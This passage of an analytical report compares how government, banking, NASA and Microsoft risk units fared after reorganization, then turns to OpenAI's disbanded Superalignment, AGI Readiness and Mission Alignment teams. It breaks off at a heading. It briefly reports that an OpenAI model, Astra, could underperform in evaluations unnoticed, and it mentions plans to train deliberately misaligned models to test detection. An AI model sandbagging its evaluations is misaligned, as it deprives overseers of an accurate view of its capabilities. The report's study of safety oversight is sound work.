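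Congress would have had less technical advice after 1995 even if it had kept the Office of Technology Assessment. The majority that closed it also cut House committee staff by a third and reduced the GAO's budget, so fewer people remained to commission or read assessments. But the seven-year gap in full technology assessments looks like a result of the closure, because no other part of Congress had that job until lawmakers gave it to the GAO.

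### The White House pandemic directorate

The National Security Council staff advises the US president and coordinates government departments. In 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the Obama administration added a directorate for global health security and biodefence to this staff. In May 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's new national security adviser, merged it with the directorates for arms control and for terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. Timothy Ziemer, who headed the health directorate, left, and some of his staff moved to the merged one.

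Two former officials disagreed about the merger in the *Washington Post* in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread across the United States. Beth Cameron, the first head of the pandemic directorate, wrote that its closure had slowed the government's response. She argued that a dedicated office would have pressed departments to act early and looked for failures before they happened. Tim Morrison, who had led the merged directorate, replied that the merger had not ended the work. He argued that the council's staff had grown too large and that biodefence benefited from being handled alongside closely related subjects. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, told Congress that he would not necessarily call the change a mistake but that "it would be nice if the office was still there".

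Events in early 2020 support part of Morrison's case. A *New York Times* investigation that April reported that the council's pandemic staff received intelligence in early January that the virus would spread to the United States. Within weeks they raised options such as keeping people home from work and closing large cities. So the staff were still doing the work and were willing to propose very unwelcome measures. The president did not adopt such steps until March.

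Whether a separate directorate would have persuaded the president sooner remains in dispute. Its head would have worked mainly on pandemics and could have argued for attention to them without weighing them against nuclear weapons. But a president who resisted one directorate's advice might also have resisted another's. Much of the early damage also had other causes, including a faulty test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In October 2019, more than a year after the merger, the Global Health Security Index had ranked the United States first among 195 countries for preparedness, which shows how poorly such rankings can predict performance in a crisis.

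The Obama staff had also left a 69-page playbook for early responses to dangerous infectious diseases. It listed questions for officials to ask at each stage of an outbreak, such as whether health workers had enough protective equipment, and named the agencies responsible for acting on the answers. *Politico* reported in March 2020 that former officials had briefed the Trump administration on the playbook in 2017 but that the administration had not adopted it. Administration officials replied that newer plans had replaced it. Those plans existed, and the health department had rehearsed for an influenza pandemic in 2019, but protective equipment was still severely short in 2020. Even with a written playbook, someone with authority has to ask its questions in time.

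President Biden restored the directorate in January 2021. At the end of 2022, Congress required a permanent Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the White House, which opened in 2023. After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, almost all of its staff left, and by that spring news organizations were describing it as nearly empty. Trump could leave the office unstaffed even though the law required it to exist. Gerald Parker, the White House official in charge of biosecurity, resigned in July.

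### Three American closures since 2025

The Office of Net Assessment was a Pentagon office that compared American military strength with that of rivals and looked decades ahead. Andrew Marshall led it from 1973 until 2015. It had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that argued for keeping the office.

Marshall's 1994 memo for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, *RMA Update*, describes how a dozen people could influence a department of that size. Marshall expected new technology and tactics to transform warfare within two or three decades. His office paid for studies of how armed forces had adopted tanks and aircraft in the 1920s and 1930s, and held three-day meetings with the services to hear how they were preparing. The office also led one of five task forces on the subject, and William Perry, the defence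 secretary, asked how the idea should affect spending. Marshall noted the weak parts of the office's first assessment, from 1992, and what it was doing to improve them.

The office's results were hard to judge. The New York Times (2025) reported that it often did risky research that others in the Pentagon were unlikely to attempt. Some of this research brought the military no immediate benefit. Many of its reports were secret, and some had only one or two readers.

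Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, closed the office on 13 March 2025. He ordered its staff moved to other jobs and asked for a plan within 30 days to rebuild it around his priorities (Breaking Defense, 2025). Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican and longtime critic of the office, welcomed a saving of more than $20 million a year. Other critics told Fox News that the office had paid for projects unrelated to its mission, and Republicans had linked it to the investigation of Trump's ties to Russia. An analyst at RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, thought the motive was at least partly political.

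The office was closed for about seven months and lost its existing contracts. Hegseth restored it in October 2025 with a smaller budget and a lower rank, according to the *Washington Post*. In June 2026 a list of senior posts from the Department of Defense (2026) still showed the director's position as abolished, so the office's head seems to have lost the direct line to the secretary that Marshall had. Part of the turn away from the distant future might have come without the closure. The Independent noted that the Pentagon already wanted more attention to immediate threats when it chose Marshall's successor in 2015.

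The second unit to close, in August 2025, was the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote long-range forecasts for the US intelligence agencies. Its main product was *Global Trends*, a public report that had appeared every four or five years since 1997 and looked 15 to 20 years ahead. In a column on the closure, *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* (QOSHE), the former intelligence officer Paul Pillar recalled that earlier editions had warned of a global pandemic.

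Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, laid off the group's staff and cancelled an edition they had already drafted. Her office, ODNI, said the draft broke professional standards of analysis, which would be a good reason to rewrite or reject it. ODNI also said the draft pursued a political agenda contrary to the president's national security priorities, but a forecast can contradict those priorities and still be right. Former officials suspected that the draft's treatment of climate change was the real problem, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. ODNI did not publish the draft, so outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth. Money seems to have mattered less, since ODNI listed expected savings for four other units it was cutting or merging but none for this group.

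The intelligence agencies still publish a yearly threat report, as the law requires. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) covers threats including AI, quantum computing and biological weapons, but mainly over the next year. The reason for the loss of the long-range edition is unusually clear, because the staff had already written it. But Gabbard could have cancelled the draft and kept the group, so the damage came from leaders' power over the findings as much as from the closure.

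In the third case, an American military university decided in 2026 to close the China Aerospace Studies Institute, which translated and analysed Chinese military writing. The Air Force insisted that the institute's mission would continue under its military staff. Mattis and Nye checked who those staff were (*China is Watching Us. Is the U.S. Air Force Still Watching China?*, 2026). They found two sergeants and a deputy's post that had been empty for more than a year, whereas ten civilians had done the research. Mattis and Nye work for a foundation that also studies China, and they argue that outside groups like theirs cannot replace the institute. Researchers could use the same method equally well to check an AI company's promise of continuity, by listing the people who did the work before and finding out which of them still do it.

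### A government that kept its unit

Singapore's defence ministry began using scenarios in the late 1980s. In 1995 the government opened a scenario planning office under the prime minister, and after the SARS epidemic of 2003 it added a programme to scan for early signs of danger. It set up the Centre for Strategic Futures in 2009 and moved it into a strategy group in the Prime Minister's Office in 2015. The centre trains officials from other departments, several of which have their own foresight teams.

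Like Shell's team, the centre changed its name and moved several times but kept its task. Political stability made this easier. The same party has governed Singapore since 1959, so the centre has never had to serve a new government that saw it as the work of opponents. Most descriptions of its influence come from current or former officials, who have reason to speak well of it.

Singapore did less well with COVID-19. It had prepared for epidemics but failed to prevent a large outbreak in the crowded dormitories that housed its migrant workers. Dormitory residents made up more than 90% of the country's cases in 2020, and the government later acknowledged that it should have done better there. The country had kept a foresight unit open for decades, but this did not ensure that anyone with the power to change the dormitories saw the danger and acted.

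The table applies the five tests to each case after its closure or reorganization, or over the unit's lifetime where it stayed open.

| Case | Continuity | Competence | Coverage | Independence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Strong | Well regarded, but hard to measure | Wide, with gaps such as Brent Spar | Some, with no power to block projects | Some, by insiders' accounts |
| General Electric | Line managers took over | Probably better on customers | Depended on what Welch asked for | Weak, since managers judged their own businesses | Strong, since planners and decision-makers were the same people |
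| Technology office | Broken for seven years, then partial | Good at the GAO, on fewer subjects | Narrow until about 2019 | Strong at the GAO | Unclear |
| Pandemic directorate | Kept in merged form | Disputed | Kept, alongside weapons threats | Staff raised unwelcome options | Weak until March 2020 |
| Net assessment | Broken for seven months | Unknown, since much is secret | Probably narrower | Weaker, with a lower rank | Unknown |
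| Strategic Futures Group | Ended | No published work to judge | Yearly report looks mainly one year ahead | Failed, if the former officials are right | None visible |
| Singapore | Strong | Few outside assessments | Wide, but missed the dormitories | Hard to judge | Some, by officials' accounts |

Some units kept going but failed the other tests, and some work passed them after moving elsewhere. Independence seems to have depended heavily on who could punish the staff. The GAO's assessors answer to an official with a 15-year term, whereas one director could dismiss the entire futures group. The comparison cannot show how often closures do harm, because these cases are famous partly for ending in a dispute, while quiet closures of useless planning departments leave little evidence to study.

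### An audit of a smaller testing office

The Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation provides better evidence than foresight units do. It oversees trials that show whether new weapons work under realistic conditions, and by law a weapon cannot enter full production without its approval. The office is therefore more similar than any foresight unit to the teams that assess frontier models before release.

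In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 118 civilians to 30, plus 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended all its contracts for outside support, CBS News reported. He expected to save more than $300 million a year from a budget of about $377 million. The Department of Defense's order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justified the cuts on the grounds that some of the office's work was redundant, was not required by law and slowed the delivery of weapons to troops.

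A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) confirmed that the changes had streamlined some procedures. But it also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some weapons. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) cited the audit in a letter criticising Hegseth for cutting the testing office without publishing an analysis to justify it.

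The GAO, unlike Warren, is not a political opponent of Hegseth, and it reported the gains as well as the losses. Its findings concern workload and skill, and do not establish that a faulty weapon has reached troops. The audit came only 13 months after the order, too early to cover most of the weapons that the smaller office will judge. The legal requirement for the office's approval did not change during those months, but the number of civilians available to check a weapon before approval fell by three-quarters.

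## Do risk staff do better apart from the builders or among them?

When an AI company dissolves a risk team and gives its tasks to product teams, it moves risk staff closer to the people who build the models. This could weaken their work, for the reasons described in the multitask model, or improve it, if engineers listen more to a colleague than to an inspector. Banks, NASA and Microsoft have changed where their risk staff sit or whom they answer to, and there is some evidence from each.

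Risk specialists can be separated from the builders by working in a different room, being paid from a different budget, answering to a different boss or having the power to stop the work. A company can use any combination of these. For example, an evaluator might sit with the engineers while someone outside the product division decides on the evaluator's promotion.

### What each side gets right

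Risk staff outside the product team are freer to report bad news because their pay does not depend on the launch. They are also less likely to share the builders' assumptions. An engineer who designed a safeguard will tend to test it against the attacks it was meant to stop, while an outsider may try others.

Outsiders can also add up risks across projects. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, quote an example from Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the financial crisis. Senior managers at some firms knew about the subprime mortgages on their books but did not realise they had further exposure through off-balance-sheet vehicles, trading partners and complex securities. Each department could have understood its own position while nobody knew the total. An AI company could make the same mistake if three product teams relied on one filter to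 catch requests for weapons advice, and each treated it as a backup for its own safeguards. One flaw in the filter would then weaken all three products.

Embedded risk staff can raise concerns early, when changes are easier to make. A specialist can ask for a different design informally in the first month of a project, but in the last week the same request means a delay, and the specialist has to overcome opposition from everyone waiting for the launch. A bank executive quoted in Bank Director's *When Do You Need a Chief Risk Officer* makes this point about risk officers, who he thinks should be involved in a decision from the start and not merely approve it at the end. Early access may also make it easier to be honest, because a finding in the first month doesn't threaten anyone's deadline.

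Embedded staff also hear things that builders would never put in a report for inspectors. If a company has a separate safety department, its engineers may decide that safety is that department's job.

The two sides worry about different failures. Embedding helps when risk staff would otherwise learn of a problem too late, and separation helps when they already know about it but someone would prefer them to keep quiet.

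### Powerful risk chiefs in the financial crisis

Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 large American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each company's risk function every year from 1994 to 2009, using an index of six measures. Four cover whether the bank had a chief risk officer responsible for risk across the whole bank, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two cover whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

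Their main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the average bank this was 4.7%. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had about 11% less tail risk in 2007 and 2008, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score was associated with 5% to 13% less tail risk, depending on the method. A 13% reduction would lower the average bank's loss on those days from 4.7% to about 4.1%, which is useful but too small to make a reckless bank safe.

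A cautious board might both refuse risky loans and hire a powerful risk chief, and the bank might have done just as well without that person. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this in what banks did after the 1998 Russian financial crisis. The banks that suffered most did not strengthen their risk functions most, as they should have if banks learned from their losses, and their risk functions remained weaker than other banks' in the years that followed.

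Ellul and Yerramilli therefore compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in how cautious banks are. The link with tail risk remained, and this comparison produced the 13% figure. But a new chief executive might appoint a strong risk chief and sell risky assets in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that such changes are very hard to rule out, although their further tests suggest that these changes cannot explain the whole result.

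The index measures the rank of risk staff more than their separation from traders. A bank could score highly even if its risk analysts worked on the trading floor, provided their chief was senior and well paid.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied whom banks' risk chiefs answered to. Across 372 American banks, they found no sign that those with a risk chief on the executive board, or a separate risk committee, had better share returns in the crisis. They also had information on reporting lines for 85 mostly larger banks. A dollar invested in the average bank in this group in July 2007 was worth about 74 cents at the end of 2008. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, banks whose risk chief answered to the board kept about 24 cents more per dollar than banks with neither reporting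 line, while those whose risk chief answered to the chief executive kept about 28 cents less.

These differences are large, but only seven of the 85 banks had a risk chief who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. In groups that small, one or two unlucky banks could account for much of the gap. A board that insists on hearing from its risk chief may also be more careful in other ways.

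Aebi and colleagues also found that, among the 85 banks, those with a risk committee did worse than those without one unless the committee met often. They estimated that it had to meet about seven times a year for the bank to do better, while the average was about four.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later provided a fairer test. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that already complied with banks that had to change, before and after the law. It also compared banks just above and just below the size limits. Risk fell after the law passed, but the paper found no evidence that the new committees and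 chief risk officers had caused the fall.

The team later extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the comparison, summarised in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). Risk was clearly lower in 3% of them, clearly higher in 14%, and not clearly different in the rest. By contrast, *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* reports that banks that set up a committee voluntarily had lower risk, especially when its members knew more about risk. These banks may again have been the cautious ones. The results also fit the simpler explanation that a risk committee helps a bank whose leaders want to hear from it.

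Separate risk experts may even make matters worse. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, note that banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives soared after many banks had appointed risk chiefs. They suggest that the risk chiefs favoured the derivatives because they wanted the highest return for a given risk. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that risk chiefs came to see the banks' safety margins as not serving shareholders, and that other managers may have become less careful once a bank had a risk chief. A separate AI safety team could come to favour more risk in the same way if it saw its job as getting each model as close as possible to a threshold without crossing it.

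### NASA's safety offices and who paid for them

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch and damaged its heat shield. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

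After three astronauts died in a fire in 1967, Congress ordered NASA to create separate safety offices. After the *Challenger* accident in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a headquarters safety office that was independent of the programmes and had direct authority across the agency. NASA opened the office but did not give its head that authority, and safety staff at the field centres still got most of their money from the programmes they reviewed. The General Accounting Office criticised this in 1990, but NASA had still not changed it 13 years later.

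In 1996 NASA began handing much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor. It dropped tens of thousands of government inspections and lost much of its own technical expertise. An outside safety panel reviewed the contract that November and found no unacceptable risk. Three years later, after several close calls, reviewers warned that cost-cutting was weakening NASA's ability to manage risk. An early review that found no problems with a reorganized AI safety team would therefore deserve caution.

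During *Columbia*'s last flight, a group of engineers studied the foam strike. The accident investigation board judged that they had the right expertise but a vague mandate and little direct connection to mission managers. The engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers cancelled the request. The programme's safety staff, who could have backed the engineers, stayed silent.

The Columbia accident supports placing risk staff among the builders, because engineers who knew the hardware noticed the danger. It also supports keeping them apart, because those engineers could not get their concerns heard, and the staff who should have helped them depended on the shuttle programme for money. Different funding might not have saved the crew, since many managers had come to see foam strikes as harmless after earlier flights survived them.

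The board wanted a technical authority to decide on launch readiness and on exceptions to safety requirements. According to Spaceflight Now, this authority was to have no responsibility for schedule or cost, and the headquarters safety office was to have its own funding and direct authority over shuttle safety. The board said it asked for these structural changes because it expected the alertness that follows an accident to fade, as it had at NASA before.

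NASA opened an Engineering and Safety Center in 2003, whose experts could investigate a problem in any programme. In 2005 it gave selected senior engineers authority over technical standards and exceptions to them, outside the programmes' chain of command. It soon replaced this arrangement with the current one, in which technical authority runs from the administrator through the chief engineer, the safety chief and the directors of the field centres. Many of the people who hold this authority work inside a programme and attend its meetings, but the programme does not fund them, and they can appeal against its decisions through their own chain of command.

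The new arrangement was tested before *Discovery*'s launch in July 2006. The safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, formally opposed flying because foam might still come off parts of the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. *Discovery* returned safely. O'Connor and Scolese were free to reach an unwelcome finding, but they could not stop the launch. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot stop a launch either.

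Later assessments of the changes were mixed. The Return to Flight Task Group, an outside panel, concluded in 2005 that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations it had to meet before flying again. Seven of the panel's members added a statement criticising NASA's leadership and saying that old habits persisted. In *Engineering Resilience into Safety-Critical Systems* (2006), Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated the new technical authority. The authority kept risk under control for a long time in about three-quarters of the runs, but in the rest it became effective quickly and then collapsed. This result supports the board's fear that success leads to neglect, although it comes from a model and not from a record of what NASA did.

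The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew before it retired in 2011, but this is weak evidence that it had become safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would be about 67%. NASA had also redesigned parts of the tank and begun inspecting the heat shield in orbit, so any improvement cannot be credited entirely to the safety organization.

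### Microsoft breaks up its security group

Microsoft is a closer parallel to an AI company, because it dissolved a well-known central team but kept the team's procedures. In January 2002, after computer worms spread through the company's software, Bill Gates told employees that security should come before new features. Microsoft set up a central group, Trustworthy Computing, and in 2004 it made a process, the Security Development Lifecycle, compulsory for most of its products.

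The process divided security work between product engineers and a separate central team. The engineers took security training, wrote threat models while they could still change the design, and ran tools that searched their code for dangerous mistakes. An adviser from the central team followed each product from the start, and the team reviewed it again before release.

Steve Lipner and Michael Howard, who helped develop the process, reported early results in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005). Windows Server 2003, which went through an early form of it, needed 24 bulletins for serious flaws over a period in which Windows 2000 needed 62. Microsoft did the counting, and the newer system differed in other ways. Still, a fall of about 60% is large, and several other Microsoft products had similar falls.

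In September 2014 Microsoft ended Trustworthy Computing as a separate unit. Its engineers went to the Cloud and Enterprise Division and its policy staff to the legal department, according to MacSurfer's *Microsoft reorgs its Trustworthy Computing group; cuts some staff*. Microsoft laid off some of the group but would not disclose how many people the group had employed, so outsiders could not tell how much experience was lost. *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy* (Lemos, 2014) reported that some security experts worried the company was playing down security.

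Scott Charney, the group's head, had started the change himself. In Microsoft's *Looking Forward Trustworthy Computing* (2014), he argued that it would speed up decisions and bring his staff closer to the engineers. Most of the group's work continued. Charney still ran the Security Development Lifecycle for the whole company, and SecurityWeek reported that the teams that tested Microsoft's defences and responded to newly found flaws moved to other groups and kept working.

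In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They forged logins with a digital signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open business and government accounts too. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after the procedure contributed to an outage, and had not yet automated the replacement. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

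The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2024 that a series of avoidable errors had let the hackers in. It called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and said the company had drifted from the principles in Gates's memo.

The break-up could plausibly have done harm, because the flaw lay between two systems, one for consumers and one for organizations, and a strong central group might have checked both. A 2024 *ProPublica* investigation reported that Andrew Harris, a Microsoft engineer, had warned for years about a weakness in a login product. By his account, colleagues in security response and in the product group resisted a fix, partly because they feared losing government business. Russian hackers later used the weakness after they had broken into American agencies. A group with more distance from product sales might have taken Harris's warnings more seriously.

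The rest of the evidence makes it hard to accept that the break-up caused the email intrusion. The two were nine years apart, during which Microsoft rebuilt much of its business around cloud services. Microsoft was not short of security staff either, as its *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) counts more than 8,500 experts. The central group had also missed a similar problem when it was at full strength. In 2012 researchers found that the makers of the spyware Flame had forged a Microsoft certificate, which was possible because one of the company's licensing services still relied on an outdated encryption method. The review board blamed the company's priorities and did not single out the reorganization. The break-up may have made later failures more likely, but nothing in the public record shows that it caused them.

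Microsoft then chose another mixed arrangement. In 2024 it appointed deputy chief information security officers for its engineering divisions and main security functions. By September it had 13, who sat on a council led by the company's central security chief. Microsoft also tied part of its top executives' pay to security and made security part of every employee's performance review, which is roughly in line with the multitask model.

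Serious failures still happen under the new owners. In July 2025 hackers bypassed Microsoft's first repair to SharePoint, its document-sharing software, and broke into hundreds of organizations. One failure cannot show that the new arrangement is worse than the old one, particularly because much of SharePoint's code long predates both.

### When each arrangement worked

Embedding worked best at Microsoft in the years after 2002, when engineers faced known kinds of mistakes and could still change the design easily. They also had a written method and Gates's instruction to put security first, and a central team still checked the result. Safeguard design and routine testing of capabilities that a company already tracks are the parts of frontier risk assessment that most resemble this. Moving this work into product teams could improve it, provided that someone outside those teams kept the tests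 up to date.

Separation seems to matter more when a finding would block a launch. NASA's safety chief could object in 2006 because the shuttle programme did not control his job, and the bank studies tentatively suggest that access to the board helps. Staff who search for unlisted dangers also need access to top managers, but for a different reason. Mikes, who studied risk departments in banks, distinguishes those devoted to measurement from those that bring top managers scenarios and expert opinions about emerging risks. Measurement can be done inside a product team, but a product team has little use for a scenario about somebody else's product.

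Separate risk staff achieved little when they had only a formal place in the organization. NASA's safety offices before 2003 lacked their own money, and the banks that Dodd-Frank required to have risk committees may not have wanted to listen to them. An organization chart would not have shown either problem.

NASA's technical authority suggests how a company might get most of the benefits of both arrangements. A specialist works with the builders from the first design meeting, but someone outside the product division decides the specialist's pay and promotion and hears any appeal. Specialists who spend every day with a product team may still come to share its hopes for the launch. The arrangement also costs more, because the company needs both embedded specialists and a central group strong enough to support them. If an AI company breaks up its risk team and says the work has merely moved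 closer to the engineers, it should be able to say who now decides the evaluators' pay and whether the evaluators can take a finding to the board without asking the head of the product.

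## What happened to OpenAI's earlier safety teams?

OpenAI closed three safety teams between May 2024 and February 2026: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. These teams mainly did research or gave advice. Preparedness and the wider safety systems group were responsible for testing models before launch. In July 2026, OpenAI put its remaining safety teams under a research executive.

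When a company closes a research team, its next model can still go through all the usual tests. Any damage is likely to come later, because evaluators depend on methods that researchers developed years earlier.

### Superalignment and its computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would have four years to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The usual training methods rely on people judging a model's answers, which stops working once the answers are too advanced for people to judge. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher and then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To check their methods, they would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether their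 tests detected the misalignment. OpenAI described this as an addition to its safety work on current models such as ChatGPT.

The company also promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever left in May 2024, Leike resigned two days later, and OpenAI told the remaining staff of about 25 that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company.

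*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never got close to the promised amount. It had a much smaller allowance, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for more. The team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

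OpenAI's promise of computing power was vague enough to be hard to break. One source told Kahn that nobody explained to the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. OpenAI also said in its announcement that the computing power was for superintelligence alignment, to which it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company.

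Four people who had worked on or closely with the team told *The New Yorker* that it received only 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, according to passages from the April 2026 article quoted by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team said that most of this came from the oldest and worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it saved the better hardware for profitable work.

The gap between 20% and 1% or 2% may look larger than it was, because OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had in July 2023, while the later figure seems to be a share of everything it had at the time. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and 200 by the following spring. At 1% to 2% of the later total, the team would have received 2 to 4 units a year. OpenAI had promised 20 units a year on a generous reading and 5 on a modest one, so the team would have received between a tenth and four-fifths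 of what it was promised.

The evidence that OpenAI failed to keep its promise of computing power is strong, even though most of it comes from anonymous sources. *The New Yorker* reported that when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. That is hard to reconcile with the defence that OpenAI meant to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year, and so had not yet broken the promise when it closed the team. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment.

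They had reason to stay anonymous. OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about this provision, and that OpenAI had never enforced it and was changing it. Until May 2024, then, the people best placed to say whether a safety team was working well could lose a lot of money by doing so.

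Leike spoke out anyway, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled for computing power for months. Five of Kahn's sources supported his account and said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when the board, including Sutskever, fired Altman and then took him back. Sutskever then stopped working at the company, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share of computing power. Another source thought the shortage had existed from the start. Either way, much of the harm to the research came before the reorganization, while the team still had its name and most of its staff.

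### OpenAI's reply and the case for merging

Altman first conceded Leike's point, writing "He's right we have a lot more to do" in a post quoted by The Blaze. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described an approach that put more weight on testing models in development and less on theories about how to control future ones. They said OpenAI needed, among other things, "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities".

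If OpenAI followed that plan, closing Superalignment could have helped it assess models before release. Tests on a real model also produce firmer evidence than arguments about a hypothetical one. But some problems take years to prepare for. In 2026 OpenAI found that Astra could underperform in evaluations without its testers noticing, which is close to what Superalignment had hoped to study with its deliberately misaligned models. Nobody can know whether the team would have found a solution by then, and researchers elsewhere in the company may have taken up the question.

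Shortly after the team closed, The Information reported another argument for the change: several AI safety experts thought that separating Superalignment from the rest of research might have been a mistake from the beginning, partly because it could set the two groups against each other. The fight over computing power makes this plausible. A safety researcher inside a large research group can share the group's computing power, while a separate team has to win its own from executives who also want to train the next model. The risk of embedding safety researchers this way is that the group's head decides which safety questions get computing power.

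Many safety researchers left OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest. The company grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700 in October 2024, according to The Obsolete Newsletter. On these figures, AGI safety researchers fell from about 4% of the staff to about 1%. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, and his count leaves out people who worked on the safety of existing products. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that "reassigned" means the same people kept doing the same work.

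### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for AGI readiness, advised executives and the board on whether OpenAI could develop and govern increasingly capable AI safely. His team studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said the team worried especially about a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI capability, Piedmont Exedra reported.

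Brundage resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he said he wanted more independence, more freedom to publish, and more time for problems that affect the whole industry. He thought some limits on what a company's researchers publish were reasonable, but OpenAI's had become too strict for him. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree.

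Brundage's departure is less damning than Leike's. He praised OpenAI as a place to work and expected it to keep investing in safety. In his farewell message, he told colleagues that people nearly always overestimate the downsides of raising concerns. That is useful evidence of independence inside OpenAI, although a senior adviser with six years at the company could probably speak more freely than a new evaluator. The limits on publishing affected outsiders more directly, by reducing what they could learn from the team's work.

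According to the same message, the economic research team, which had recently been part of AGI Readiness, went to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and some projects went to Mission Alignment, a team that Joshua Achiam was then building. The other staff would join various teams, but Fortune (2024) noted that Brundage did not say which. Maginative's *Senior OpenAI Policy Leader Miles Brundage Departs the Company After Six Years* reported that OpenAI had not announced who would take over his responsibilities.

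Campbell left soon afterwards. She told colleagues she could not see a place inside OpenAI to continue her work, which had covered tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents and whether AI systems might be conscious. Her experience shows that spreading a team around a company can leave a specialist without a job to move into, but one person's case can't show that the whole team's work stopped.

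Altman had announced Mission Alignment on 25 September 2024, only a month before Brundage left. Its purpose is hard to pin down because two reports describe very different jobs. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a team that promoted the company's stated mission (to ensure that AGI benefits everyone) among employees. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes OpenAI's broader description of a team that worked to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values".

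By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded this team as well. It moved all seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". Any project that Brundage had handed to Achiam in 2024 therefore needed another owner within about 16 months. In July Achiam, who knew the history of those projects, told colleagues that he was leaving. Even if four-fifths of a team's projects survived each transfer, fewer than two-thirds would survive two transfers.

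The only transfer to Mission Alignment that OpenAI's staff described publicly was from AGI Readiness. Gizmodo suggested that Mission Alignment was the successor to Superalignment, but a team of seven could hardly have taken over a research programme designed for a fifth of the company's computing power.

### Preparedness loses two heads and gains a third

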